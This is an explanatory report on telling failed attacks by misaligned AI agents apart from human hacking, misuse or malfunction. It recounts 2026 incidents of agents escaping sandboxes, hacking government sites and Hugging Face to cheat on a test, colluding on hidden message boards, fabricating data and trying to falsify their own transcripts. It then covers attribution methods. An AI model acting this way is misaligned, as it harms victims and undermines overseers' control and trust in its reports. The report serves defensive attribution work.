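# How a failed attack by a misaligned AI could be told apart from human hacking, misuse or malfunction

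## What has to be explained after a failed attack, and the rival explanations

When a security team finds a blocked intrusion in its logs, it usually knows what the attacker tried but not who the attacker was. Attribution means reaching a reasoned judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who or what carried out an attack, at whose direction and why. For most of the history of computing, the candidates were people and the programs they had written. In 2026, several AI systems attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, so investigators now also have to consider whether an AI system launched an attack without being asked to. The traces of such an attack look much like those left by other attackers.

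On 17 June 2026, a US Department of Education website that publishes statistics about schools received more than 200,000 requests. One contained database code in a failed attempt at SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a command where the site expects a search term and hopes the database will run it. In the forty seconds before that request, the site had received a series of strange inputs where a state's code number belongs. A technician who noticed all this would have known the time and text of each request but very little about the sender, because the requests came through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand. The sender could have been a criminal, a foreign intelligence service, a bored student, a badly written download script or an AI.

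Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, concluded that AI sent the requests, probably while looking up a fact about school counsellors. The requests matched a question in a public test of web-searching ability, including the school year and four states named in the question. More than 10,000 of them also carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone can add such a tag to a web address, so it proves little by itself, but 99.6% of the tagged requests used the search settings needed for that one question.

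### The terms

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions without a person approving each one. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes agents more simply as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep them away from other systems and the internet. Each run can leave a transcript, which records the agent's instructions, its actions, their results and, if the developer keeps it, its reasoning. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes before it acts, and it may not reflect what drives the action. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model again, which investigators can't do with a human suspect.

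An AI is misaligned if it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. This definition includes both an agent that tries to break into a website to answer a question about school counsellors and one that attempts a takeover, meaning it tries to gain lasting power or resources that people could not take back. None of the incidents disclosed since July 2026 was a takeover attempt, and several partly succeeded, so they are imperfect examples of a failed attack by a misaligned AI. They are still the best-documented examples available.

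Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions of "loss of control" over AI and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be and whether people could still recover. One US Senate bill includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which would seem to cover the Department of Education probe. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude the probe. Stix and colleagues worry that this confusion makes early warnings harder to spot and encourages people to raise false alarms over lesser events.

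### Three questions with separate answers

An investigator has to establish what acted, whether any person directed it, and what caused its behavior. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the engineers training ROME, an agent for software work, faced all three questions. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the odd traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

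That settled what had acted. The agent's prompts contained no instruction to mine cryptocurrency or to open the hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, so it had not been directed to do either. The cause is much less clear. The engineers describe the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. That may well be right, but it does not explain why this agent mined cryptocurrency rather than doing something else.

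An outsider can often establish less. On 28 May and 9 June 2026, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen carried attack code and apparently failed. Cable and colleagues think AI agents sent them. They are not confident whose agents these were, although the tactics resemble those of agents they had linked to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot read the agents' instructions without knowing who operated them, so it is still unclear whether a person asked for the attack and why a search for old divorce records led to one.

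In *Deviant Machines*, Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) collected incidents made public between February and September 2026, leaving out those in which a person had directed the misuse. For each incident, they separately rated their confidence that an autonomous agent had performed the actions and their confidence in the stated reason. They rated the second "high" only where someone had run a controlled comparison or independently corroborated the reason. Across the sixteen rows of their table, confidence in the actor is high in thirteen, while confidence in the reason is high in one, medium in seven and low in eight. The one high rating for the reason went to a set of economic experiments on AI agents that set prices, where researchers could vary the conditions and watch what changed.

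The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data, is the most closely studied case, yet it is rated only "medium" for cause, with the note "contested". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, presented the attack as models working on a benchmark test. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI forming their own view of the agents' reasoning.

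The thirteen high ratings should be read with care because, in every one of those rows, a party that reported the incident had run the agents or supplied the model, and so could consult records that no victim has. A defender who has only some odd lines in a log is in a much weaker position. The only row that rests on a victim's account has the lowest ratings, low on both counts. In that incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, and an anonymous human operator later came forward.

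An explanation can also change after the actor is known. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had reached real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player hunts for a hidden piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable computer. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The company consistently identified its models as the actor, but at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It relied partly on the models' own reasoning, which included statements that they were in a simulation. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic concluded in September that this reasoning had been biased towards seeing the situation as a simulation.

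### Five rival explanations

Most explanations an investigator might propose after a blocked intrusion fall into five types, and each type implies a different set of answers to the three questions.

| Explanation | What acted | Did a person direct the attack? | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attacking by hand | People, using ordinary software | Yes | The attackers' motives |
| People using an AI as a tool (misuse) | An AI | Yes | The motives of whoever gave the order |
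| A fault with no goal behind it (malfunction) | An AI or an ordinary program | No | An error in software or configuration |
| An AI cheating or overreaching to finish an assigned task | An AI agent | No, a person set only the task | The drive to complete the task |
| An AI seeking power or resources for ends of its own | An AI agent | No | An end that nobody assigned |

An attack is undirected when an AI attacks a target that no person asked it to attack. Words such as "seeking" here describe a pattern of behaviour and don't imply that the AI has a mind.

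Misuse differs from the undirected cases in that someone instructed the AI to attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that criminologists had already distinguished crimes committed with AI from crimes committed by AI, and had seen that crimes committed by AI raise additional problems of attribution. The distinction can blur when someone hides commands in a web page that another person's agent reads, and the agent then attacks on that stranger's orders. This is still misuse, even though the user's own instructions would look innocent.

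A malfunction can look hostile from outside. An Anthropic employee's agent started several sub-agents under outdated instructions that bypassed permission checks, and one of them deleted other jobs on the system. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the deletion as probably unintentional, but it would be hard to tell from sabotage in a log. The tests that separate a fault from goal-directed behaviour (behaviour that changes with circumstances to keep producing the same result) need more than one such event.

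Cheating and overreaching share a row because both serve a task that somebody set. A cheating agent games the grading, while an overreaching agent seeks the real answer by unauthorised means. One internal OpenAI model did both in one job. Asked for earnings data by county, it tried throwaway email addresses, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys and logged in with one. When that produced no data, it made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart.

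Overreach seems to be the best-supported explanation for most of the failed attempts found so far. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of a web-security service through which agents had been routing requests. The records contain three apparently failed attacks, on a university library, a public data service and an Australian health-statistics agency. In each case the agents had an ordinary retrieval task and turned to hacking after normal methods failed. Cable and colleagues link two of the three attacks to OpenAI through shared targets, tactics and timing. Their records are incomplete, so they cannot rule out attempts that went further.

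Evidence for an AI pursuing its own goals is much weaker. ROME comes closest, because computing power and a hidden way out of the network are useful for almost any purpose and the agent's tasks required neither. Still, nothing in the engineers' account suggests a plan for using them. An AI may also seek resources only to complete its task. During one capture-the-flag exercise, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address and continue the exercise. An investigator who saw only the search for money could easily pick the wrong row of the table.

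Several of the explanations can be true together. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026), quotes a statement from OpenAI that gives an example. A testing company called Irregular had misconfigured an exercise, which let models reach the internet, and the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model mistook the real website for part of the test and exploited it. The incident involved both a fault and an AI working towards a goal, so a report that mentioned only one of them would mislead.

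Misuse and overreach can combine just as easily. For example, a criminal tells an agent to rob one company, and the agent, finding the way blocked, breaks into a supplier the criminal never mentioned. Overreach could also gradually become the pursuit of power, if an agent gathered resources for a task and kept them after the task was over. The same action cannot both serve a goal and serve none, so it helps to explain an incident action by action rather than look for a single label.

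### Why a failed attempt is hard to recognise

A failed attempt is worth explaining because it can expose a model's tendencies while the damage is still small. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs in July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code, and the programmer refused. The institute reported that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

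An attacker's response to an obstacle is also evidence. At the Australian health-statistics agency, a security filter blocked the download of a dataset. A probe for a weakness followed minutes later, and then a request fetched the same file from a server the agency used to prepare new pages. The file was public, so an intruder looking for secrets is an unlikely explanation.

But blocking an attack also cuts the record short, and very different attacks can start the same way. Someone stealing records, an agent looking for a school statistic, and an AI collecting footholds for a takeover attempt might all try SQL injection first. If the probe of the Department of Education had worked, the agents' actions over the next few minutes might have revealed its aim. Because it failed, Cable and colleagues had to infer the aim from the surrounding requests, and they say the purpose of the strange inputs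 just before the probe is unclear without the agents' reasoning.

A blocked attempt also gives defenders little reason to investigate. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that Australian defenders blocked 308,735 malicious connections on a single census day. They identified and blocked the 130,000 addresses responsible, but it is hard to imagine anyone investigating who or what was behind each one. The Department of Education heard about the June probe from outside researchers on 25 September and said it had seen no impact on its services.

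Even partial success can go unnoticed. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) reports that Australian systems failed to detect an OpenAI agent's breach of a health data portal in June, and that the government learned of it only on 10 September. Two weeks later the prime minister still could not say whether the agent had entered three other government sites. Developers also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found only three of the four capture-the-flag incidents.

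## How the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI's models

For a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models had carried it out. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but no suspect, while OpenAI had the agents' own records but did not know to search them.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and they were trying to cheat. They escaped their sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass, and broke into part of its production systems. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

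The agents collected passwords and administrator accounts, but OpenAI and the outside investigators both found that they did so to get a passing score on a test, so this was not a takeover attempt. The attack did not fail completely. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. But Wijk and colleagues report that activity against Hugging Face dropped on 12 July, partly because the agents had found little that helped them fool the program that scored the test.

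Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack, first from a staging machine and then inside production systems | Nobody connects the tests with Hugging Face |
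| 16 July | The company discloses an attack by an AI agent, operator unknown | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert reveals an attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | The company confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Staff realise that both companies are probably investigating one incident |
| 21 July | | OpenAI publicly names its models as the attackers |

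### Hugging Face's first picture

Hugging Face caught the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts and looks for related ones. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company then used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, and they did in hours what would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

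Hugging Face described its investigation in a technical timeline dated 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reprinted the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had taken over someone else's sandbox and were using it as a staging machine. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face copied some of the agents' logs from that machine, which few victims ever get to do. It recovered about 17,600 actions from these logs and matched them against the logs of its own platform.

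An attacker controls its staging machine and could leave a false log there, but it would also have to falsify Hugging Face's logs to make the two match. The match was therefore good evidence that the commands on the staging machine and the damage inside Hugging Face belonged to one campaign. It did not identify the operator. Tracing the traffic back one step would have led to the staging machine's owner, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal who had left an application open to anyone and was not involved in the attack.

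The log may also explain why accounts disagree about when the attack began. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, but OpenAI's list of events puts the first leak from a production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The earlier date fits the start of the agents' activity on the staging machine.

On 16 July Hugging Face correctly told the public that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It described thousands of actions across many short-lived sandboxes, with control channels that moved automatically between public services, an operation that people would struggle to run by hand.

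Hugging Face said it did not know which model had powered the agents. It said the model could have been either a jailbroken hosted model, meaning a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had tricked, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses suggest misuse, in which someone outside the AI companies used a model to attack Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI was testing its own models, with safeguards deliberately reduced to show their full hacking ability, and nobody there had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Hugging Face had correctly worked out that AI agents carried out the attack, but its guesses wrongly implied that a person had directed them to do it.

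According to the disclosure, the agents' software appeared to be built on a harness for security research. This was a clue that the attack had come from a hacking test, but a criminal could use the same software, and Hugging Face had no particular reason to suspect that a leading AI company had lost control of an experiment.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, which was sensible if a criminal was behind it. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred to "the attacker's agents". When OpenAI came forward the next day, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

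### The signals OpenAI missed

By then OpenAI had been receiving warnings for two months. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it needed that was missing from its task. The note was in Artifactory, the internal server from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and in time these became a message board. On 13 May another agent looking for the same file used a leaked login token to search Hugging Face.

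OpenAI's report describes the 13 May episode as one agent's search for a protein database file, but Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs of broader activity. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and mapped parts of the platform's network. OpenAI confirmed that it had privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing these findings. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have found direct evidence linking the May activity to the July attack.

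In Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who reviewed the findings, calls the OpenAI agents' probing of Hugging Face in May a clear warning sign that could have prevented the July attack. It might have, but only if someone had seen the probing and understood what it was.

On 26 May, agents used Artifactory to reach the open internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The report does not describe any response.

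The alert of 27 June is more troubling, because the staff who handled it correctly identified what had caused it. A monitoring tool had flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries one network entrance after another. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The staff on call nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop, perhaps because they took the port sweep for a normal part of a hacking test. The alert did not show that the agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

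Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach of its own systems after the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage, which prompted an internal investigation. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and added software that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

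This proved that agents taking the test would take over a system that OpenAI had given them only for fetching software, though it did not show whether they would attack another company. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, reported the weakness to Artifactory's developer and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response did not then know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although the responders of 27 June had already identified it.

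OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring it now runs on its agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the June alert also reached people who could have acted on it. Another change addresses failure to act on alerts more directly. OpenAI's responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

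### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the contact a day earlier, based on an August talk by OpenAI staff, but the company's later report gives the 17th. Less than two weeks before the contact, OpenAI's responders had found agents from a hacking test in control of a server. In hindsight, they clearly resembled the attacker Hugging Face had since described, an autonomous agent built on security-research software.

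The alert of 19 July came from a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. A monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving the system that controls identities and permissions. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Its investigators therefore reached the Hugging Face case while looking into a separate attack, six days after the one on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, the connection might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

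Material from an earlier ExploitGym run led the investigators to an account on an outside storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The agents had been storing stolen data and attack tools there. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own breach. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

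The credentials showed that whoever had filled the storage account held at least two of the secrets that Hugging Face's attacker had taken. OpenAI's report says only that this made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. That caution is justified because the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, where another intruder could have found them too. A secret from inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence than a leaked login, but the report does not say which kind the two were.

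The server name pointed to OpenAI in particular, but it did not prove that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack. An outsider who had broken into the server could have sent an attack through it, just as the agents sent theirs through the Modal customer's machine. Someone could in principle also have planted the name as a false flag, to put the blame on OpenAI.

The two companies' separate investigations led to the same storage account, which connected the cases. But the account was little help in identifying the attacker. It belonged to an ordinary user of the service whose credentials had leaked onto the internet, so anyone who found them could have logged in.

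These clues overlap, since the credentials came from the storage account, but coincidence is unlikely to explain all of them. They made it very likely that there was a single attack and that it had passed through OpenAI's network.

The remaining steps depended on records that only OpenAI had. With these, OpenAI's investigators could trace a private 731 MB file from CyberGym, a related hacking test. The file went from Hugging Face to the staging machine and then, at 17:28 UTC on 12 July, into OpenAI's own test environment. An outsider using OpenAI as a relay would be very unlikely to have left the stolen file there. The agents' transcripts also showed them organising the attack among themselves.

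In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said they had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. A company has little to gain by falsely confessing to an attack, so OpenAI's statement that its models were responsible deserves considerable weight. Its account of the models' motives, and of its own response to the early warnings, needs more checking. The account of the motives has already changed somewhat, since Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, which is also cheating, and that stealing answers mattered less.

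### If OpenAI had kept no logs, not looked or not spoken

OpenAI might have made the match of 20 July even without its own transcripts or server logs, because the match relied largely on files in an outside account and on what Hugging Face had found. But OpenAI would then have known that the attack came through its network without knowing why. Its models might have acted without being told to, an outsider might have taken over the server, or an employee might have told a model to attack Hugging Face. The theft of test material makes an ordinary criminal unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against an employee who wanted a better score. Investigators need the agents' prompts to rule that out. Logging did not guarantee usable records, because some of the agents were working on ways to falsify their own transcripts.

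Hugging Face could have worked out part of the agents' motive on its own. The logs from the staging machine included submissions to the test, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The company inferred from this kind of evidence that the agents were trying to cheat. But it published that inference six days after OpenAI announced the same motive, and OpenAI had contributed to the analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

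If OpenAI had not investigated on 19 and 20 July, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, though it is unclear whether anyone there had understood its importance before OpenAI called. The obvious next step would have been to ask OpenAI about it. But the two companies had already been in touch on 17 July without making the connection. Without searching its records, OpenAI could have replied in good faith that it knew of no attack, or that someone must have broken into its server too. The case would then probably have been recorded as a crime by unknown people using an AI, with OpenAI as a second victim.

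If OpenAI had said nothing, tracing the attack would have been left to outsiders, who have shown they can do a fair amount of this work. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx and three co-authors describe about 18,000 posts by agents on a small German volunteer wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to a web-search task. The investigators think these agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They also believe OpenAI had discovered the board and said nothing. The public learned of it only when the investigators published their findings in September.

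The Hugging Face attack also left a public trail. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by another group of outside researchers, uses it to reconstruct much of what the agents did. It reports that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test, which is good evidence of motive obtained without OpenAI's transcripts. But it was published two months after OpenAI had named itself as the operator, so the researchers knew whose agents they were studying. Otherwise, they might have learned from the trail only that some AI agents were taking ExploitGym. OpenAI does not maintain that test, so its name would not have identified the operator.

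The server name would have remained the best clue, but a company's name in an attacker's logs is easy to misread. Schneier thought that if the model had come from a Chinese company, there would have been an international crisis. If that company had also said nothing, a government could easily have mistaken a model's cheating on a test for a state attack.

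## How cyberattacks are attributed to people and states, and what carries over to an AI

Since the late 1990s, investigators have been tracing large intrusions to states, at the risk of blaming the wrong one. Their methods carry over well to an attack that may have come from an AI, but the clues they usually rely on carry over much less well.

### How investigators reach a judgement

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides an investigation into three layers of questions. Technical questions are about how the attack worked, such as how the intruder got in and which servers sent commands to the malicious code. Operational questions are about the kind of operation, such as how much preparation it needed, whether it belonged to a longer campaign, and whether an insider helped. Strategic questions are about who was responsible and why. An investigation can start at any layer,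 and an answer in one often raises questions in another.

The strategic answers are usually the least certain. A log may show exactly which flaw an intruder used, but investigators can rarely infer a motive from code, so they look for other sources. In 1998 the US government discovered Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into military, energy and space agency networks. Investigators started with the logs, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which they checked to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

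Failed attacks rarely get this treatment. The damage from an attack can also mislead investigators about the attacker's intent. Rid and Buchanan note that a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident that happened while the intruder was looking around.

Many investigators keep track of the evidence using a scheme from the US Department of Defense. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each step of an intrusion by four features: an adversary, a capability (the tools and techniques), the infrastructure that delivers it, and a victim. Lines join the features into a diamond, and an investigator follows them from known features to unknown ones. For example, an investigator might trace a malicious program on a victim's computer to the server it contacts, then find that the server controls programs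 on other victims' computers. No line in the basic diamond runs straight from the victim to the adversary, so the investigator has to go through the capability or the infrastructure. Each feature has its own confidence value, and the adversary is usually unknown at first.

The Diamond Model also separates the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who stands to benefit. This distinction helps with an AI, which can be an operator without a customer. But an overreaching agent is harder to classify, because the user who set the task may benefit from an attack they never wanted.

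Once investigators have some evidence, they need a way to compare explanations. Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter the habit of choosing a favourite explanation early and then collecting support for it. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, then checks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose, however striking it is. The analyst tries to reject explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a single item that could be wrong or forged, and says what new evidence would change it.

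Intelligence agencies usually attach a level of confidence to an attribution. In American practice, high confidence means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means sparse or doubtful information. Confidence is different from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have high confidence that it is fair and still give the next toss only a 50% chance of landing heads.

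Rid and Buchanan doubt that attribution can become routine. They call it an art, report that working analysts dislike checklists, and criticise the Diamond Model's mathematical notation for suggesting more precision than the model has. They have a point about the notation, since Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately let each user decide what a confidence value means. The model is still useful as a record, because empty entries show what has yet to be established.

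### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Reporters lost their Wi-Fi, and the Games' website went down, so spectators could not print their tickets. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, spread through networks and wiped files.

Researchers soon found clues in Olympic Destroyer that pointed to at least three culprits, and Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, reviewed them. Its file-wiping code resembled that of Bluenoroff, an offshoot of the Lazarus Group, which researchers link to North Korea. It also shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3 and one function with malware from APT10, both Chinese groups. And it spread much as NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, had.

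The 18.5% overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds because the APT3 tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, points out that analysts can measure what percentage of bytes two programs share, but still need an expert to work out what the number means.

The best clue pointed to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a Rich header, a little-known block of data that lists the tools used to build them. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reports that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file wiper was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware. This suggested that the same people had built both on the same system.

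Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the program itself and found that someone had copied the Bluenoroff header into the wiper. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out. The program's start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. When the researchers built a similar program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header.

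The researchers also found another copy of the wiper with a header that appeared genuine. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built this copy less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels. They had removed a one-hour delay before the computers shut down, so they were probably in a hurry, and Securelist thinks they forgot to add the forged header.

Kaspersky has given two slightly different accounts of how close the trick came to working. One, on Securelist, says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. The other, *The Olympic False Flag*, says the match led researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, and that they looked again because the motive and other details did not fit.

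According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, the Kaspersky researcher Kamluk was certain that the attackers had planted the evidence but did not know who they were. An answer came only in October 2020, when the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this and other attacks. As a motive, it pointed to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their flag at the Games, which was imposed because of state-sponsored doping. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) added that the GRU had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. SecurityWeek quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as assessing "with high confidence" that the GRU was responsible. The American charges are accusations, not convictions.

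If the charges are right, Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to NotPetya was a real clue, because the same two officers helped write both programs. Talos had been wary of the resemblance. Olympic Destroyer contained unused code connected with the exploits that NotPetya used, and Talos thought the author had probably planted it to mislead investigators, though it might have been left over from an abandoned feature. An investigator who has found one planted clue can easily become too suspicious of genuine ones.

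### Which clues still work

Working hours are one of the most familiar clues. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors noted that the officers' control servers were active during business hours in Shanghai and inactive at lunchtime, at night and at weekends. An AI agent's activity instead follows the schedule of the test or training run it belongs to, which is how ROME's engineers connected their firewall's alerts with their agent. Timing can therefore still identify an AI, but mainly for someone who has a list of those runs to compare it with.

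Language is even weaker evidence. Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers had written the Careto malware partly because it contained slang that non-native speakers would be unlikely to use. A language model can produce slang in many languages, and its choice of language may come from its instructions, its training or something it has just read. Rid and Buchanan already considered both working hours and language fairly easy to fake, and with an AI both can mislead even if nobody is faking them.

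Reused tools can also mislead investigators. Researchers were reasonably sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared parts that were not widely available. That argument depends on the shared parts being rare. Everyone who uses a popular AI model is using the same weights, so their attacks can share the model's habits, such as how it names things in code, which weakness it tries first, and what it does when an attempt fails. Two unconnected criminals could ask it for similar attacks and get similar results. An investigator used to human hacking groups might then mistake their attacks for a single group's campaign.

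Investigators could also make the opposite mistake and attribute one campaign to several groups, because an agent can write new code for every target. Style can still help identify the model, but not who was using it.

Investigators of human attacks often find an organisation by first finding a person. The security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" through registration data to a man called Chen Ping, and used photographs from his online album to connect him to a military headquarters in Shanghai. An AI agent may instead be traceable through an account. If it runs on a commercial model, the provider will usually know which customer paid, when the requests arrived and, if it stores the requests, what they contained. Investigators can ask the provider to search its records for commands found in the victim's logs.

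Paid infrastructure is a less reliable clue than it used to be. A rented server leaves registration and payment records, but an agent with no money is likely to use other people's machines and stolen logins, as OpenAI's agents did. Human hackers also do this. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish infrastructure that the adversary controls from infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary. They note that the intermediary may not know about the attack, and that the victim will often mistake the intermediary for the attacker.

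An AI model has to run on some computer, wherever it sends its attacks from, so computing capacity is a new clue, and a more useful one for larger operations. Suppose that each of the 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's log had required a model to process 50,000 tokens, or fragments of words, at a price of $5 per million. The 850 million tokens would cost about $4,250, which an ordinary criminal could pay. An operation a thousand times larger would cost more than $4 million and leave far fewer suspects. The difficulty of an attack can also narrow the list. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's equipment and probably centrifuges of the same type for testing, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. An attack that only the most capable AI models could carry out would narrow the suspects to the few organisations that had them.

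The developer's logs are potentially the best new source of evidence, and they change who can attribute an attack. Rid and Buchanan argued that only states had the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. But a company that runs an AI agent may already have the agent's instructions and every command it issued, which is more than most intelligence agencies could hope to intercept. If the attacker is running a stolen or openly published model on private machines, no developer has these logs, and investigators have to rely on evidence from the hardware and the hosting firms.

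Motive needs the most rethinking when the attacker may be an AI. Investigators usually infer motive from the target. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, product designs suggest a competitor, and military plans suggest a spy. An overreaching agent takes whatever it thinks will help with its task, which could be any of these. Asking who would benefit may therefore lead investigators to blame an innocent government or company. It is better to ask what task would make the target useful, and to compare the target with public tests of AI systems. Outside researchers explained the probe of the US Department of Education this way.

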